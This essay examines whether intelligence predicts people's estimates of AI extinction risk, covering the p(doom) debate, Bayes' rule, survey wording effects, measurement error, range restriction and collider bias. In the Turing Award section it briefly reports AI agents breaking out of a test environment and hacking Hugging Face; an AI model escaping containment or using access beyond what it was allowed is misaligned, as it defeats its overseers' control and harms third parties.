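# Whether intelligence predicts a person's views on AI risk

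## The claim that intelligence predicts views on AI risk

AI extinction risk is the probability that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction, usually by a stated date such as 2100. In 2023 the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* called for making its reduction a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many writers use the broader term "existential catastrophe", which also covers any comparably permanent collapse or loss of human control. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

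Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people who quote a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The figures Axios collected vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has given 99.99%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern AI, calls any number a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

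No experiment can settle which side of the AI risk debate is right, so people on both sides also look at who holds each view, and especially at how intelligent those people are. Cognitive ability, or intelligence, means performance on tests of reasoning such as IQ tests. Cognitive style is how a person tends to think, for example reflectively or open-mindedly. It is distinct from ability, since a very intelligent person can still be dogmatic. A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures move together, and its square is the share of the variance in one measure that the other explains. People in this debate constantly refer to superforecasters, who are generalists with top records on scored, mostly short-run forecasting questions, and to domain experts, who are specialists in the subject of the forecast, with or without a forecasting record.

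### How people make the claim

The simplest version of the argument is that many clever people are worried about AI, so the worry is probably sound. In September 2026, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, the UK's science academy, signed an open letter calling AI development an emergency. The number of signatories later rose to almost 200, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’*. The signatories observed that AI models now work at the level of top mathematicians in many parts of mathematics, and inferred that the models are probably about as strong in fields like cybersecurity and the design of biological agents. But a reader who cannot judge that inference can rely only on who signed the letter.

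On a more modest version of the claim, the worry of intelligent people is a reason to look into AI risk. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, wrote that he had long worried more about climate change, but knew that "a lot of very intelligent people" disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI, so he started reading about it. Afterwards he took the problem more seriously, but was still far too uncertain to press any particular position on others.

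Sceptics of AI risk also appeal to the intelligence of people who share their view. The essayist Richard Hanania introduced an exchange with the psychologist Steven Pinker by calling Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson "two of the smartest anti-doomers alive". People worried about AI commonly reply that clever sceptics have not engaged with the arguments. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who now works on safety, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that many machine learning researchers have not taken the time to read the safety papers and so find the worry easy to dismiss.

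Gowers's account of his own views supports that answer. He describes a debate as having layers, starting with the objections that come to mind at once, followed by the common replies to them and then the replies to those. Until recently, he writes, his own objections came from the first layer. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone. Gowers mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anybody. The recording was never released, and Gowers suspects that his arguments were too basic to interest Yudkowsky. His ability was never in doubt, so the problem was that he had spent too little time on the question. If his case is typical, the people to listen to are those who have studied the arguments, and an IQ test would not identify them. Not everyone who studies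 the arguments ends up worried. LeCun, for example, has been debating them in public for years and remains unworried.

### An idea that eats smart people

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, wondered whether something about very smart minds leaves them open to a kind of religious conversion about AI risk. He raised the idea in a talk at a conference in Zagreb in October 2016, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) with the subtitle "The Idea That Eats Smart People". The talk criticized the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book, also called *Superintelligence*, which argues that a machine able to improve itself could rapidly surpass human intelligence and destroy humanity in pursuit of its own goals. Cegłowski said that many who believe this are "freakishly smart" and can out-argue anyone.

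He gave several reasons to think so. The idea appeals to people who enjoy long chains of abstract reasoning, and no experiment could test that reasoning with the technology of 2016. He called it string theory for programmers. It also offers committed atheists the comforts of religion, because they imagine building what is effectively God and gaining immortality. It flatters programmers by implying that trillions of future lives depend on what a few of them do. Enthusiasts also give each other credit for outlandish conclusions, which they see as a sign of courage.

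These reasons rest on Cegłowski's view that his being persuaded of something is poor evidence for it, because he is easy to persuade. As a young man, he used to drive home through the Vermont woods listening to a radio show about the paranormal, and would arrive convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. In such cases he recommends taking the "outside view". If visitors in robes make an ironclad case that a UFO is coming, someone taking the inside view weighs their arguments, while someone taking the outside view notices the robes and the remote compound and concludes that this is a cult.

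The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, published *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* in January 2017. Its central reply is that human psychology is weak evidence about external reality. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason lost money. The way to win the bet was to study the engineering. MIRI grants that an idea's cranky appearance is some evidence against it, but adds that "argument screens off evidence from authority", meaning that once a listener has weighed the argument, how the person making it comes across should count for little.

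The reply is logically correct. An idea's appeal to clever people may explain why they believe it, but the idea may still be true. Cegłowski's cultural reasons, if they hold, can weaken the evidence that comes from so many clever people being convinced, but they don't affect the arguments themselves. He seems to have known this, because half of his talk addresses those arguments. He argued, for instance, that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, so a disembodied superintelligence might be no better at managing people. MIRI answered that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to deal with the cat. He also argued that complex minds are likely to have complex motives, and MIRI answered that a corporation is complicated but has the simple goal of making money. Exchanges like these bear on whether AI is dangerous, regardless of how intelligent the participants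 are.

MIRI's reply that argument screens off authority holds only for a listener who can tell a good argument from a bad one, and Cegłowski doubted that he could. Someone in his position has to rely on facts about the people making the argument, such as whether they have a record of being right.

### Three claims in one

Talk of intelligence and AI risk usually runs together three claims.

1. *Ability predicts the view.* Abler people give higher estimates of AI extinction risk than other people do, or lower ones.
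2. *Ability predicts accuracy.* Abler people do better on forecasting questions that somebody can later score.
3. *Ability predicts being right about AI.* Whichever way abler people lean on AI risk, that side is more likely to be correct because they lean that way.

Researchers can test whether ability predicts people's views on AI risk by giving them a reasoning test, asking for their risk estimates and computing the correlation. They can use a forecasting tournament to test whether ability predicts accuracy. But they can only infer whether more able people are right about AI, because the outcome lies in the future, and if it is extinction, nobody will be alive to check the estimates.

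The inference cannot start from the survey alone. By Bayes' rule, the fact that able people are worried should change someone's odds that the risk is serious by the ratio

P(able people worry, if the risk is serious) / P(able people worry, if the risk is negligible).

If Cegłowski is right that clever people fall for the idea whatever the facts, the probability that they worry might be 0.6 whether or not the risk is real. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, and their worry is no evidence, however strong the correlation in the survey. If their judgement does respond to the facts, the probabilities might be 0.6 if the risk is real and 0.2 if it isn't. The ratio is then 3, and someone who began at odds of 1 to 9 (a probability of 10%) should move to 3 to 9 (25%). The survey result could be the same in both cases. The same reasoning applies to sceptics who point to clever people on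 their own side.

Any reason to think the ratio is above 1 has to come from other evidence, most obviously accuracy on questions with known answers. If more intelligent people forecast better in general, they may also forecast better on AI risk. But scored questions mostly resolve within months or a few years, and forecasters can often look up how similar cases turned out and learn from their misses. Extinction caused by AI has no past cases, and forecasts of it may concern dates decades away. The skill could carry over fully, partly or not at all. Accuracy on scored questions also doesn't show which way more intelligent people lean on AI risk. If they divide in the same proportions as everyone else, they have no distinctive view to adopt. Even if they had one, how far to defer to it would be a separate question.

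### The 2018 Turing Award

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. They are closely matched in eminence and in knowledge of the technology, yet they disagree sharply about AI risk.

In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", as NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reported. In the same interview, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he said that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, but that it would be "very foolish" to assume a figure as low as 1%. A month later he put the chance at 10% to 20% over the coming decades, in a Guardian interview summarised in 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). Hinton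 does not intend these figures to be precise enough to show, as they would if taken literally, that at least half of the danger falls in the first ten years. He told the Guardian that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over, and that he was not predicting anything, only conveying that something extremely serious might really happen.

Bengio declines to estimate p(doom). When Rob Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in April 2026 and recalled that he had said 20% in 2023, Bengio replied that there are no data from which to calculate such a figure. He thinks the probability could be small or large, and that even a 1% chance of something really terrible is unacceptable. He seemed no calmer in a late November interview, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026).

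LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun blamed badly built containment and called the incident "totally preventable". Hinton described the same break-in to the Guardian as science fiction come true.

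The award honours research, so it is at best a rough measure of reasoning ability, and three people are too few to establish a correlation or rule one out. They do show that very able people can hold either view. Bengio has held both. In 2019 he had already read some of the safety literature and was not much troubled by it, but he changed his mind after the release of ChatGPT, presumably without having become more intelligent. He says that he had wanted to feel good about his work, and that love for his children eventually outweighed this. LeCun also gives a psychological explanation for the view he opposes, citing "paranoia" among safety-minded staff at AI companies. Wiblin remarked that each side explains away the other's views like this, and that he finds such explanations unpersuasive when they are applied to him.

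### What a correlation says about one person

Suppose a survey did find that more intelligent people give higher estimates of AI extinction risk, with an illustrative correlation of r = 0.2. If two people were picked at random, how often would the more intelligent one give the higher estimate?

Assume that both measures follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Take the difference between the two people in ability, and the difference between them in estimated risk. These differences are also normal, and they have the same correlation, r. The abler person has the higher estimate exactly when the two differences have the same sign, and for normal variables the probability of that is

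1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

If the correlation between intelligence and worry about AI risk is r = 0.2, the more intelligent person in a random pair is the more worried one about 56% of the time (1/2 + arcsin(0.2)/π ≈ 0.564), compared with 50% for a coin toss. In roughly 44 pairs out of 100, the less intelligent person is more worried.

| Correlation (r) | Share of variance explained | Chance that the abler person has the higher estimate |
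|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 80% |

These percentages are approximate because real risk estimates do not follow a bell curve. Many people answer close to zero, and a few answer very high.

Even if ability and worry about AI were weakly correlated, exceptionally able people would still disagree widely. At r = 0.2, people who score two standard deviations above the average in ability, which puts them in roughly the top 2%, would give risk estimates that average 0.4 standard deviations above the general average. But their estimates would vary almost as much as everyone else's, and about a third of them would be less worried than the average person. A split like the one between Hinton and LeCun would therefore be unremarkable.

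The same correlation looks much larger in a comparison of groups. If r = 0.2, the average estimates of the top and bottom quarters of people by ability differ by about half a standard deviation, which a survey of a few hundred people would easily detect. The claim that intelligent people are more worried about AI could therefore be true and still be nearly useless for guessing what a particular intelligent person thinks. A person's p(doom) would be equally weak evidence of their intelligence. Of two strangers, the one with the higher p(doom) would be the more intelligent only 56% of the time.

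## Measuring ability and measuring a view

To replace the illustrative r = 0.2 with a real figure, a researcher needs a score for each person's ability and another for their view of AI risk. A poor test or a vague question usually makes the correlation look smaller than it is. Some combinations of test and question can also make a correlation appear where none exists.

### Tests of ability and style

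The most trustworthy measure of cognitive ability is an IQ test that a psychologist gives in person, such as the Wechsler or Stanford-Binet scales. It takes an hour or more and covers many kinds of reasoning. Its publishers first give it to a representative sample of the population so that they can set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. Testing people this way is too expensive for most surveys, so most researchers use a cheaper measure.

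Many Americans have already taken a long, supervised test, the SAT or ACT, to get into college. Scores on these tests correlate with IQ at about 0.8 to 0.85, according to figures quoted in Scott Alexander's *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs*. But the tests cover only verbal and mathematical skills, and few people outside the United States have taken them.

Anyone can take a short online test, but nobody supervises it, and often nobody has worked out what an average person would score. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies and teaches reasoning, gave a set of cognitive tasks to about 3,700 people. The results ranked those people against each other but didn't show which score corresponded to an IQ of 100, so its founder, Spencer Greenberg, estimated that score from the participants' education levels. The missing average doesn't affect a correlation, because adding the same amount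 to every score leaves r unchanged.

The cognitive reflection test is shorter still, with three questions in its original version. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The right answer is five cents. Ten cents comes to mind first, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Many people get none of the three right. In the sample for *The paradoxical decline and growth of trust*, a psychology study, 17% scored three and 48% scored zero, so the test could not distinguish between people in roughly the bottom half.

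Psychologists disagree about what the test measures. Its designer meant it to measure whether people stop to check an intuitive answer, which is a matter of thinking style, but the questions also require arithmetic. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* concluded that the test predicts people's decision biases because it measures numeric ability. A published commentary on that paper replied that high scorers are also less likely to believe in God or the paranormal, which has nothing to do with arithmetic, and that many of the studies showing this had controlled for cognitive ability. Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, found that the test predicts a wide range of beliefs and judgements better than ordinary maths tests do. They also showed how to measure the same trait with questions that involve no maths. Such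 questions suit research on AI risk, where people often give their opinion as a number.

Numeracy is skill with numbers and probabilities. A typical test question is to convert 1 in 1,000 to a percentage. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* notes that numeracy often correlates with scores on the cognitive reflection test and correlates strongly with intelligence. A study that measures any one of the three is therefore partly measuring the others.

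People taking a test of actively open-minded thinking don't solve problems but rate how far they agree with statements about themselves and about good thinking. One such statement is that it is right to stick to important beliefs even when the evidence contradicts them, and agreeing with it lowers the score. A dogmatic person may sincerely claim to be open-minded. Even so, *Is IQ related to actively open-minded thinking?* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) found a correlation of r = 0.43 between these scores and IQ among 670 people in Clearer Thinking's research. At that level, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would have the higher open-mindedness score about 64% of the time.

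Because of this overlap, a researcher who measured only open-mindedness could easily credit it with an effect of intelligence. Suppose that intelligence correlates with worry about AI at 0.3 and open-mindedness has no effect of its own. Open-mindedness would still correlate with worry at 0.43 × 0.3, or about 0.13.

### Self-reported IQ

The easiest way to measure intelligence is to ask people their IQ. LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning where AI risk has long been a popular subject, did this in its yearly surveys. According to *2012 Survey Results*, 382 of the 1,195 respondents reported an IQ, with an average of 138.7. Only about one person in 200 has an IQ that high. The 378 respondents who took a free online test averaged 125.6.

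Reported IQ correlated with both SAT scores and the online test, but SAT scores and the online test did not correlate with each other. Two good tests of the same ability should correlate, so either one of these was bad or the respondents were too similar in ability for the correlation to show. The data also contained simple errors. Among people who gave an SAT score on the newer scale (600 to 2,400), the standard deviation was 1,433.7. Real scores could not be that spread out, so somebody must have typed in an impossible one.

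Alexander, who ran the survey, concluded in 2012 that the true average was in the 130s and that self-reported IQ was not as terrible a measure as people thought. His later analysis, which used Clearer Thinking's data, was less favourable. One mistake was that the website he had used to convert SAT scores to IQs matched the percentiles of the two tests directly, as if they correlated perfectly. If the correlation is 0.8, people two standard deviations above average on the SAT will average only 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in IQ, which is 124 and not 130. A better conversion lowered the average for LessWrong's 2014 survey from 140 to 132.

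Self-reported SAT scores also leave out people who have forgotten theirs. In Clearer Thinking's data, these people averaged 104 on the cognitive tasks, compared with 116 for those who remembered. People who reported an IQ from an earlier test gave an average of 131 but scored 114 on the tasks. Alexander mainly blames unreliable internet tests for this gap, and he thinks even official tests stop working above about 135. His revised guess for the average LessWrong IQ is 128.

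An inflated average does not by itself weaken a correlation. The order of the scores matters much more, and self-reports ordered people fairly well, with a correlation of 0.54 between reported and tested IQ. But among people who claimed an IQ above 140, the correlation was -0.02, so a claim of 155 was no better evidence of a high tested IQ than a claim of 142. A quarter of the IQs reported in the 2012 LessWrong survey were 145 or higher. Those reports cannot be used to rank the forum's most intelligent members, or to test whether the most intelligent of them were more worried about AI.

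### What the question asks

Researchers can measure a person's view of AI risk by asking how worried they are or by asking for a probability, and the two measures can rank the same people differently. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), gave an example in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, had told a New York Times podcast that she had to be optimistic about the risk of AI causing extinction. When pressed for a number, she said maybe 15%. Someone frightened by a 5% risk would rank above Khan on worry and below her on probability. Worry also depends on both how likely people think an outcome is and how bad they think it would be.

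A probability is more precise, but only if everyone is estimating the same event. Most surveys define the event in a sentence. Before its 2022 tournament on existential risk, FRI spent about six months writing definitions, and Karger says participants got three pages on what an AI-caused existential catastrophe meant.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) shows how much that sentence matters. It describes an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Each received one of three questions at random. In the table, "the outcome" is human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species.

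| What probability do you put on... | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances causing the outcome? | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing the outcome? | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| future AI advances causing the outcome within the next 100 years? | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

None of these is a question about AI extinction risk alone, because permanent disempowerment counts too.

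The question about losing control got the highest answers. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome, so the answers should have been no higher than those to the general question. Chance would rarely produce a gap this big in groups of this size. The wording probably made people think of a particular story, which made the outcome easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year limit lowered the mean by less than two points, which could be chance. The researchers may think that nearly all of the danger lies in this century, or they may not have paid much attention to the date.

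Almost all the respondents also answered another question, in which they had to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. They divided 100% among long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with extinction as the example of extremely bad. Both the assumption and the broader category should, if anything, raise the figure, yet the mean for extremely bad outcomes was only 9%, presumably because respondents also had to assign probabilities to the good outcomes.

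Estimates of when such machines will arrive varied even more with how the question was asked. The answers implied a 50% chance in 17 years when respondents had to say how many years it would take to reach that chance, and in 34 years when other respondents had to give the chance for fixed numbers of years.

For these reasons, comparing surveys is risky. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the general question, the median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% band, against 5% for the AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests several reasons for the difference, including who chose to attend, a change to the wording, the use of bands and more than two further years of AI progress. Nobody can tell from the two surveys how much each reason contributed.

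### Means, medians and log-odds

Even for one question and one group, the correlation depends on how the analyst handles the answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculated that the middle 90% of the AI researchers' 1,321 answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%. The mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high figures.

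An ordinary correlation on the percentages is sensitive to that minority, because an answer of 70% lies more than two standard deviations above the mean. Answers of 0.01% and 5% lie only about a fifth of a standard deviation apart, so they count as nearly the same, even though the second probability is 500 times the first.

Many forecasting researchers prefer log-odds, which for a probability p are ln(p/(1 - p)). In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, the evidence tripled the odds of 1 to 9. On the log-odds scale, multiplying becomes adding, so evidence of a given strength moves everyone by the same distance wherever they start. On this scale 0.01% becomes -9.2, 5% becomes -2.9 and 70% becomes 0.8, so the person who says 5% is now closer to the one who says 70% than to the one who says 0.01%.

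Switching scales can reverse a result. Take ten imaginary people, five of them abler than the other five:

| Group | Answers | Mean | Median | Average log-odds, turned back into a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abler | 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 60%, 60% | 24% | 1% | 2.9% |
| Less able | 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% | 7% | 5% | 6.6% |

The abler group is far more worried when judged by the mean, but less worried when judged by the median or the log-odds. The main difference is that members of the abler group disagree more with each other, which a single correlation would not show.

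An answer of 0%, which many AI researchers gave, has no finite log-odds. An analyst has to replace it with a small number, and the choice matters because 0.1% has log-odds of -6.9, while one in a million has log-odds of -13.8. A rank correlation avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the answers, which is the same for probabilities and log-odds, but it ignores how far apart the answers are. It is probably the best default for testing whether more able people tend to give higher estimates. Someone deciding how much money to spend on AI safety has more reason to care about the mean, since a 60% risk would justify far more spending than a 1% risk.

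### Percentages and "1 in X"

FRI found a much larger effect of format when it surveyed the public for comparison with its tournament. Several hundred people, recruited online, gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. FRI later showed the same people about ten events of known probability, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked them to answer again in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

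Karger's explanation is that people who name a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. In a follow-up, his team removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest remaining number. They may have been bad at judging small probabilities, or they may have picked the lowest number to mean "very unlikely". If they just meant "very unlikely", neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million was really an estimate.

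The Forecasting Research Institute had changed two things at once, the list of rare events and the form of the answer. Readers commenting on its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) disagreed about which mattered more, and one proposed repeating the test with the same events written as percentages. The form may matter on its own, because people generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5%", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). If so, a person who wants to convey a given low level of alarm will pick a smaller probability when answering in the form "1 in X" than when answering with a percentage.

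The lower figure may not be more accurate, even though people had more information when they gave it. A list of rare events can bias answers towards the probabilities it gives, but it can also correct them. When Karger asked the podcast's host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to about 1 in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. Karger's colleagues are using questions with known answers, like this one, to find out which formats make people more accurate.

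As of September 2024, FRI had not repeated the test on superforecasters or domain experts. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because most experts already had views on AI risk and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. Grace and colleagues hoped that quantitative training would also make AI researchers less susceptible. Both guesses are plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still change an estimate by a factor of 600.

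Asking for a probability as a percentage creates a problem for studies of ability. Suppose two people both think human extinction from AI is extremely unlikely. The less numerate one writes 1%, because that feels like the smallest number available, and the more numerate one writes 0.001%. Across a survey, this difference would make higher ability correlate with lower estimates even if ability had no connection with what people believed. Researchers can guard against this by also asking whether extinction from AI is more or less likely than some familiar event, which requires no skill with decimals.

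### Do people hold a probability at all?

A more radical objection is that most respondents have no probability of AI extinction in mind and make one up to answer the question. FRI's result supports this, because it's hard to say that somebody believed in a 2% risk if a list of rare events could change their answer to 1 in 30 million. Grace and colleagues accept that large effects from seemingly unimportant changes in wording are evidence that their own respondents' forecasts are inaccurate.

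Defenders of numerical forecasts cite tournaments on world politics, where forecasters get feedback that is unavailable for forecasts of AI extinction. The Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It* cites a four-year forecasting experiment as evidence that pressing experts for numbers adds useful information. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that even skilled forecasters are limited in their ability to forecast rare or unprecedented events.

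The AI researchers' answers look steadier on average. Between 2022 and 2023, the median stayed at 5% for the general question and 10% for the question about control, and neither mean moved by much more than a percentage point. But these are averages over different samples, and the average of many made-up answers would be steady too. A better test is to ask the same people the same question a few weeks apart. If those who gave high answers the first time do so again, they have some lasting opinion, even if the exact figure is arbitrary.

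So the objection can be partly right, and psychologists can measure how far it holds. They use reliability, which is the share of the variation in a set of answers that reflects lasting differences between people rather than noise. If reliability were 0, the objection would be entirely right, and the answers could correlate with ability, or with anything else, only by luck.

### Correcting for measurement error

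Noise in either measure makes a correlation look smaller than it is. Suppose that each person's score is a true value plus a random error, and that the errors have nothing to do with each other or with the true values. The errors then add nothing to how much the two measures vary together, but they make each measure more spread out. Its standard deviation grows by a factor of one over the square root of its reliability. Since a correlation is the shared variation divided by the two standard deviations,

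observed r = true r × √(reliability of the ability test × reliability of the opinion measure).

If the true correlation is 0.3, the ability test has a reliability of 0.8 and the opinion question has a reliability of 0.6, a survey will on average find a correlation of 0.3 × √0.48, or about 0.21. Dividing 0.21 by √0.48 recovers the 0.3. The weaker observed correlation is easier to miss. A study needs about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 180 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.21.

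Using self-reported IQ would shrink the correlation further, because self-reported and tested IQ correlate at only 0.54. If tested IQ correlated with people's real opinions at 0.3, self-reported IQ would correlate with their survey answers at about 0.13 (0.3 × 0.54 × √0.6).

Asking the same question several times and averaging the answers raises reliability. Kauk put the general question from the researcher survey to 241 AI language models, five times each. A single answer had a reliability of 0.54, and the average of five had a reliability of 0.85, which matches the standard formula, 5 × 0.54 / (1 + 4 × 0.54) = 0.85. People would remember their first answers, so a survey of humans would need to vary the wording or wait between rounds.

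The correction works only for random error. It can't fix a test that gives consistent scores but measures the wrong thing. It also fails when the errors depend on ability. If numerate people write smaller numbers for the same opinion, dividing by √0.48 makes the resulting false correlation about 44% bigger.

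## Choosing whom to compare

Correcting for measurement error gives the correlation among the kind of people who took the survey. The correlation in the wider population may be quite different, because many of the groups in this debate, such as AI researchers, LessWrong members and the staff of AI safety organisations, are unusual in their ability, their level of worry about AI, or both.

### Restricted range

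Suppose ability and worry about AI correlate at r = 0.3 in the general population. A researcher who surveys only computer science professors will probably find a weaker correlation. Nearly all professors are very able, so ability varies little among them, while everything else that affects worry varies as much as in the general population. Differences in ability therefore explain little of the variation in their worry.

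Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard correction, which estimates the population's correlation from the sample's. Rearranged to run the other way, it is

r in the sample = u × r / √(1 - r² + u² × r²),

where r on the right is the population's correlation and u is the standard deviation of ability in the sample divided by that in the population. If the sample has half the population's spread, a correlation of 0.3 falls to 0.15 / √0.9325, or about 0.155. A researcher would then need about 325 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it, instead of 85.

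Even a moderately selective group can have only half the population's spread in ability. If ability follows a bell curve, the top quarter of the population has about that much. The top 2% has about a third, which would cut the correlation to roughly 0.1.

The effect is large in real data too. *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (2019) cites a two-part Swedish driving test in which the correlation between the parts fell by more than half when researchers looked only at people who had passed the first. It also cites a psychology programme that ignored scores on the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, when choosing students. Those scores correlated with performance in several courses at 0.55 to 0.70, much more strongly than they usually do in programmes that select on them. According to *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, the psychologist Cyril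 Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it ranks the people who passed it. It would be the same fallacy to conclude from a weak correlation among AI researchers that ability has little to do with worry about AI in general.

To apply the correction, researchers need to know how widely the population's scores vary on the same test, and *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* warns that they often have to guess. The correction also assumes that opinions vary equally at every level of ability, which would be false if people of higher ability disagreed with each other more. Finally, it assumes that only ability determined who entered the sample, but AI researchers got into the 2023 survey by publishing papers, which takes an interest in AI as well as ability.

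### Selection on both traits

If ability and worry about AI both make people more likely to enter a sample, the two can correlate within the sample even when they are unrelated in the wider population. For example, suppose that half of a population of 400 are able and half are worried, with no connection between the two. Then 100 people are both able and worried, 100 are only able, 100 are only worried, and 100 are neither. Everyone who is able or worried joins an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. Of its 200 able members, 100 are worried. All of its 100 other members are worried, because they would not have joined otherwise. Within the forum, ability and worry correlate at -0.5.

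Statisticians call this collider bias. *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) gives the example of a party after which some guests have a fever, either from tainted sandwiches or from flu they already had. Having flu and eating the sandwiches are unrelated among the guests as a whole, but any feverish guest who avoided the sandwiches must have had flu.

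They also prove a rule for the direction of the bias when the two traits are unrelated in the population. The rule compares two products. The first is the entry rate of people with both traits times the entry rate of people with neither. The second is the entry rate of people with only the first trait times the entry rate of people with only the second. If the first product is smaller, the sample will show a spurious negative link, and if it is larger, a spurious positive one. If they are equal, there is no bias. The table applies four entry rules to the same 400 people.

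| Who joins | Entry rates (both, able only, worried only, neither) | Able members who are worried | Other members who are worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone able or worried | 100%, 100%, 100%, 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Everyone able or unworried | 100%, 100%, 0%, 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Mainly people who are both | 60%, 10%, 10%, 5% | 86% | 67% |
| Each trait doubles the chance of joining | 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% | 67% | 67% |

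So a correlation within a forum could be positive or negative even when the true correlation is zero. Researchers can't tell the direction of the bias without knowing the entry rates, which they rarely do. Small (2017), *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, simulated university admissions and found that correlations among admitted students depended as much on the admission rule as on real causes.

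Comparing a forum's members with the general public does not solve the problem, as research on gifted people shows. *Bright, but allergic and neurotic?* reported higher rates of depression and generalised anxiety among members of Mensa, a society for people who have scored in the top 2% on an IQ test. But Williams, Peyre and colleagues (2022), in *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity*, point out that children typically take IQ tests because a parent or teacher has noticed a problem. Highly intelligent people with problems are therefore more likely to join Mensa than those without them.

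Williams and colleagues instead used UK Biobank, a health study that gave its participants cognitive tests. The 16,137 people who scored at least two standard deviations above the UK average had 31% lower odds of general anxiety than people in the middle range. UK Biobank's participants are also volunteers, and are healthier than the general population, but they didn't join because someone had suggested an IQ test.

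Like Mensa, LessWrong may attract an unrepresentative group of intelligent people. If the forum mainly draws intelligent people who already worry about AI, its members will be more intelligent and more worried than the public, even if intelligence and worry are unrelated.

### What to control for

Even in a sample with none of these problems, a correlation between ability and worry may be due to something else that affects both. Age is one candidate, since scores on many reasoning tests decline as people get older, and older people may also feel differently about new technology. Sex is another, at least for tests on which men and women score differently. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, women generally expected less extreme outcomes from AI, both good and bad. A high IQ doesn't change anyone's age or sex, so a researcher can safely control for both by comparing people of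 the same age and sex.

It is harder to decide whether to compare only people who have read the same amount about AI risk, because ability may be one of the reasons people read the arguments. Suppose that ability correlates with reading at 0.4, that reading makes people worry and correlates with worry at 0.5, and that nothing else connects ability to worry. Ability and worry will then correlate at 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, but they won't correlate among people who have read the same amount. A researcher who controlled for reading and reported that ability has nothing to do with worry would be wrong, because ability leads to worry through reading.

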